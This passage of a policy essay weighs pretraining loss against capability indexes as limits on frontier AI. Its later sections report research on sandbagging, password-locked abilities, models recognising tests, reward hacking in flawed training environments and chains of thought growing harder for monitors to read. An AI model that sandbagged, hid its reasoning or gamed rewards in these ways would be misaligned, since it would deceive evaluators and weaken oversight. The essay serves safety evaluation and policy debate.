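After Kaplan's reply, outsiders had a second company to compare. The table combines Anthropic's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, as 机器之心 reports them. AECI scores are on a different scale from the published ECI.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
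| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
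| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, it fell at an annual rate of about 0.043, roughly twice as fast. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because it starts with a model Anthropic had already announced and ends with one it was using only internally. METR also sees an acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, but a less clear one than at OpenAI. It suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI's acceleration was partly due to catching up.

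OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures are not comparable because they come from different test data. Claude 1, a model from 2023, had a loss of 0.313, which on OpenAI's scale would be far beyond the range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities.

### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its advantages as a basis for limits are that it summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

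His first objection is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. His main examples are OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. At that ratio, a 0.002 difference in loss should correspond to less than one point. Much of the remaining gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

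A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. In Anthropic's figures, the three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores range from 130 to 140.5. A limit of 0.240 would have stopped the internal model of August 2026 and allowed Opus 5.5, which scores slightly higher.

These examples show that a loss limit can stop the wrong model, but not how much it would slow progress overall. Ivanov tried to estimate that slowdown using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

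At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their progress (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent) would have continued without any improvement in loss. If the same held under a cap, a gain of 10 points would take about 17 months instead of 9.

Ivanov treats a halving as the most that a cap could achieve, and he doesn't know whether the result applies to closed frontier models. Companies under a cap would move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than it was in his data, but they might also run out of improvements that a fixed base model can support. Nobody has tried frontier development under such a cap, so the estimate is best read as evidence that a cap would slow progress without coming close to stopping it.

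### Making a model's loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, and they could easily make a model predict text slightly worse without making it less useful.

As a crude example, suppose that OpenAI multiplied by 0.97 the probability its unreleased model gives to each correct token, and spread the rest over nonsense. Since $-\ln 0.97$ is about 0.030, the model's log-perplexity would rise from 0.732 to 0.762, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI could later undo the change to restore the stronger model. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

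An auditor with access to the model would probably catch tricks like these. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are harder to object to because they resemble ordinary research decisions:

- A developer can change how it lowers the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, towards the end of pretraining.
- It can add other training objectives, or use a method such as text diffusion that does not train the model mainly to predict the next token.
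- It can leave a mismatch between the format of the training data and that of the test text.

Each can raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. A developer might even have a good reason for such a choice, since some base models with higher loss did better after further training in the weight decay experiments described earlier. An auditor would then have to judge why a company chose a setting, which is much harder than checking a number.

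Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate in this way. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing. To get a low capability score, a company would have to make its product worse or misreport its results, and an auditor has a better chance of detecting a false report. The argument is sound for a product already on sale but less convincing for an unreleased model, whose score a company could lower by testing it with too little reasoning time or poor tools. An index used for limits would therefore need rules on how testers run each model.

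Stein-Perlman considers perplexity very easy to manipulate. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial but thinks that most other plausible measures are easier to game. Using a secret text would defeat changes aimed at one dataset, but not a general change such as spreading 3 percent of the probability over nonsense.

### More pressure on reinforcement learning

The third objection is about safety. If a rule restricts only pretraining, companies have a reason to take a smaller base model and apply much more reinforcement learning to it. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks this could make models more dangerous.

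Reinforcement learning takes place in *environments*, which each combine a task with a procedure for awarding reward. If the procedure is flawed, a model can earn reward by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task, and intensive training strengthens that habit. Anthropic runs thousands of environments. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

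Kaplan also presents results from an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, and the models are listed from the weakest base to the strongest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He interprets this as a sign that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison also does not test the main claim directly, which would require two models of equal ability, one with a strong base and moderate reinforcement learning and the other with a weaker base and much more reinforcement learning.

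Pachocki has an opposing concern, that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought has become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can also improve with pretraining, and he considers it riskier overall to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

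The published evidence does not show which danger is greater. Heavy reinforcement learning can produce misaligned behaviour through the kind of flawed environments Kaplan describes, and better pretraining may make that behaviour harder to see because of the changes in chains of thought. Both dangers are reasons against a rule that covers only one stage of training.

### One limit for different tokenizers

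Manheim raises a more technical difficulty with setting a single limit on loss per token. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token on the same text and would look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are right about this problem, because developers can report bits per byte instead. Ivanov's study used losses that did not depend on the tokenizer.

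Choosing a common text is harder. OpenAI's private code is a good test for OpenAI, but the company would have to share it with other developers, who could then train on it or tune their models against it. OpenAI's models may also be more familiar with the company's programming style. An independent organisation could supply newly written text instead, but each new text might be easier or harder to predict than the last, in which case the same limit of, say, 0.30 bits per byte would be stricter on one than on the other.

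One fix would be to define the limit relative to a fixed reference model. The evaluator would run that model on each new text and forbid any base model that needs, for example, 10 percent fewer bits than the reference model to encode it. This corrects for much of the difference in difficulty between texts, although newer models would still have an advantage on text about recent events. The evaluator could reduce that advantage by using several kinds of text and leaving out passages that depend on news.

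A simpler first step would be for each company to track its own models on its own fixed set of text. Don't Worry About the Vase considers the trend within one family of models the most important information at first, and Kaplan likewise reads the proposal as one that laboratories could apply individually. Separate curves can show whether each company's progress is speeding up, but companies would still need a common measurement to make a limit equally strict for everyone and hold one another to it.

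### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and also track three other things: the general capability of models after post-training, measured by an index such as the ECI; their ability to evade monitoring; and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much people remain involved. Outside evaluators working within the companies would test the strongest unreleased models, since those are most likely to accelerate research.

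He also connects these measurements with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait for a set period before using it to develop more capable AI, so that evaluators have time to examine it. The proposal would not restrict pretraining, but Anthropic has separately taken a step that does. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for alignment research and securing its model weights.

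Measuring the finished model captures the effects of reinforcement learning, but it happens later than measuring loss. By the time a capability score is available, the model exists, and someone could steal it or use it without permission. A joint rule would keep the advantages of both measurements by requiring a developer to stop at whichever limit it reaches first. With limits of 0.89 on OpenAI's loss scale and 145 on the AECI, the loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 after pretraining, and the capability limit would have stopped o3 after reinforcement learning. A developer would also gain less by artificially raising a model's loss, because the finished model would still have to stay under the capability limit.

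## Whether a general score can warn of dangerous capabilities

Anyone who sets limits on frontier models based on their loss or a capability index is using general ability as a proxy for danger. But the harms named in developers' safety frameworks are much more specific, and a model can become more capable of causing one of them while its general score hardly changes.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation has to establish

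*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes how these frameworks work. A developer specifies in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological weapons. Evaluators then test whether a system has that capability. In a *threat simulation*, for example, novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and the evaluators compare the success rates.

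Trials that compare novices working with and without a model are expensive for the precision they offer. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of another 20 succeed with it, the model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44 points.

A single success can show that a system has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools, prompted it badly or stopped too early. Showing that a system lacks a capability is therefore harder, yet developers often need to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by citing an upper bound on the risk the models pose.

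The result of a capability test can change a great deal with *elicitation*, the work that goes into an agent's tools, prompts and surrounding software. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used general scores, such as ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots, to predict how AI agents would perform on three benchmarks, including a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on each benchmark. Models with the same general score could therefore get different results in cybersecurity, depending on elicitation.

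### How an average hides a field

Suppose that text about one field, such as virology, makes up a share $w$ of the test text. The average loss is

$$L = w\,L_{\text{field}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{rest}}.$$

If a field makes up 0.1 percent of the text and the loss is 0.75 nats per token throughout, a 10 percent improvement in that field lowers its loss to 0.675. The average loss over all the text falls from 0.750000 to 0.749925, or by 0.01 percent. At the rate METR found for OpenAI's models since February 2026, the average falls by that much about every four hours.

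More test text would reduce the random error, but even an exact average would not show which text the model had become better at predicting, because a 0.01 percent improvement on everything else would produce practically the same number.

A capability index has the same weakness if few of its tasks concern the field. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions that tested a proxy for this knowledge, but the filtering hardly affected their general knowledge. A general score would rate them about the same as models trained on the unfiltered data.

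Average scores are more informative when abilities rise together, as they often do when a developer trains a larger model on a similar mixture of text. They are least informative when a developer changes what a model learns about one field by filtering the data or adding specialised training.

### Measuring loss on one field

Evaluators can avoid much of this dilution by measuring loss separately on text from the field that concerns them. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, benchmark scores in each area closely tracked compression of text chosen to match that area, which supports this approach. But the areas were broad, the questions were short, and none of the benchmarks tested a dangerous capability.

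Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show real ones. They filtered medical content out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then measured loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields.

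In the largest model, the most effective filter raised the loss on medical text to the level that an unfiltered model would reach with 1/7,000 of the computation. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in other subjects. Those with the finer filter gave far fewer correct answers to health questions. Rathi and Radford caution that loss somewhat favours their method, because the method acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. The exam results are therefore important evidence that the models had really lost the ability.

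Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on biological data in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein, so their loss measures surprise as a text model's does, although they can use the sequence on both sides of the gap.

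For a model with 650 million parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats and changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats. If one protein in a thousand in a general test set were viral, an increase of 0.4 nats on those proteins would raise the average loss by only 0.0004 nats. Loss on viral proteins alone is therefore a better measure of this change than the general average.

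Average viral loss was a less reliable guide to performance on a task. Maiwald and colleagues also had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Filtering significantly raised the loss at every model size, but it significantly worsened the rankings only in the two largest models, where their correlation with the measurements fell by 0.068 and 0.124.

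Even the loss on one field is an average. In the largest model, the retrovirus family accounted for about 78 percent of the total increase in viral loss among the families with enough test sequences. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the mutation rankings had become worse. An evaluator interested in a different family would have learned little from the overall viral loss.

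A model can also have an ability despite a high loss. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied a DNA model whose developers had left many viruses out of its training data. They trained it further on viral sequences and used a simple statistical readout of its internal activity to predict the virulence of influenza strains. The model's perplexity on the sequences dropped sharply, but the best correlation between predicted and actual virulence improved by only 5 percent. Most of the information the readout used was already in the model when its perplexity was high. The data covered only one kind of virus and the predictions were only moderately accurate, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high loss as proof that a model lacks an ability.

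### From predicting text to carrying out a task

Maiwald and colleagues calculated their mutation rankings from the protein model's own probabilities, so the task is unusually close to what the model learns in training. Carrying out a cyberattack differs much more from predicting text about cyberattacks. A model can predict a security report well if it has learned the terminology, the usual format and the common kinds of flaw. An attacking agent has to find a flaw in a particular system, notice when an attempt has failed and try something else. Published reports usually leave out most failed attempts.

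Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, completes a 50-step task 36 percent of the time. With 99.5 percent reliability per step, it succeeds 78 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning or better tools could produce that gain without changing the base model's loss.

### The case for an early alarm

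A general score could still warn of dangerous capabilities, even if it cannot establish what a system can do. The company can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so an unusually fast drop in loss gives evaluators time to prepare their tests and the company time to protect the model's weights.

Loss also reveals differences between models that are too weak to complete the tasks. Rathi and Radford first tried exam questions on their smaller models, but even those trained on unfiltered data scored too low to show whether filtering had worked. Loss on medical text did show a difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. In the protein models, too, loss showed a difference at sizes where the mutation rankings did not. This sensitivity makes early warning possible, but it also means some warnings will be about differences with no practical effect.

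An evaluator could get a more specific warning by comparing the change in loss on text from a sensitive field with the change on all other text. If loss on security text falls by 10 percent while loss on other text falls by 2 percent, the developer may have added a lot of security data. The evaluator would then have a reason to run cybersecurity tests first.

### Hiding an ability from the test

Another argument for loss is that it may be harder to fake than a task score. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research found that some models did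 worse at arithmetic, without being told to, after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability.

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Those models are now old, but newer ones are still aware of testing. In the audit that Kaplan presented, the best-behaved Claude model was also the most aware of being tested.

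A base model's loss is probably less vulnerable. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its loss on every kind of text in its training data, so a habit of predicting some of that text badly would tend to disappear. The test can consist of ordinary documents, with no question, reward or sign that a good score has consequences. The model also cannot write out a plan before its probabilities are recorded.

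This argument is based on how training works, not on experiments, and it covers only base models. Post-training does not reward good predictions of arbitrary text, so it would not necessarily correct a model that predicted certain subjects badly. Researchers could test the argument with models that show an ability only when given a password. If the models failed questions in the relevant field without the password but still had low loss on text from that field, the loss would be evidence of an ability that the task score missed.

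The argument gives no protection against a developer that wants the loss to look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some further training to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden. A developer should have much less reason to manipulate the loss if a low loss leads only to more tests than if it leads to a ban on further training.

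### Abilities that nobody forecast

Yudkowsky objected to Pachocki's common limits on the grounds that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. The objection also applies to warnings, because a warning needs a level that triggers it. In the passage Manheim reproduces, Pachocki himself writes of the coming capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today".

Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by this, because they think there is already enough reason to slow AI development. That answer works for a general limit, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide what to test. A general score can indicate that a model is more capable than its predecessors, but someone still has to think of the dangerous task and build a test for it.

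*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) mathematically models what happens when tests do not keep up. In one example, the rate at which tests detect dangers drops to 0.1 beyond a certain level of severity, perhaps because evaluators lack the resources to design new tests. The chance that they never notice a system has crossed the danger threshold is about 0.1 in the more favourable of two scenarios and 0.4 in the other. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and do not estimate the real risk, but they illustrate why an alarm is of limited use if the tests it triggers have large gaps.

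Loss also does not show what a model tends to do. A developer could train one copy of a base model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, and the pretraining loss would be the same for both. O'Shei (2026) similarly argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that an agent's behaviour with access to outside software cannot be inferred from perplexity. Evaluators have to examine the finished system to learn whether it follows its instructions, misuses its access or tries to avoid supervision.

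### Setting off further tests

A workable rule would require a new round of task tests whenever a base model's loss falls a set amount below that of the last model tested. The rule depends only on earlier test results becoming less reliable as the base model improves, not on a particular danger beginning at that point.

Such a rule would miss some important changes. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, though their capability scores differed greatly. Larsen and colleagues think that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The rule would therefore need other triggers, such as a large increase in reinforcement learning, a jump in a capability index or access to powerful new tools.

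Missing a dangerous model could cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 models have a new dangerous capability, and the alarm goes off for 4 of them and for 19 of the other 95. Evaluators then run 23 rounds of tests, 19 of which find nothing, and miss one dangerous model. At $2 million a round, they save $154 million by not testing the other 77 models, but that is far less than the loss if the missed model helped someone cause a disaster costing billions.

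False alarms delay projects and take up the time of scarce experts, and if most alarms turn out to be false, staff may start to treat the tests as a formality. Evaluators can reduce this burden by starting with automated tasks and running trials with people only if the results are worrying. Developers also train few frontier models in a year, so they can test each one whether or not its general score raises an alarm. Evaluators can then run tests earlier or add more when there is an alarm, but they should never cancel a test because there isn't one.
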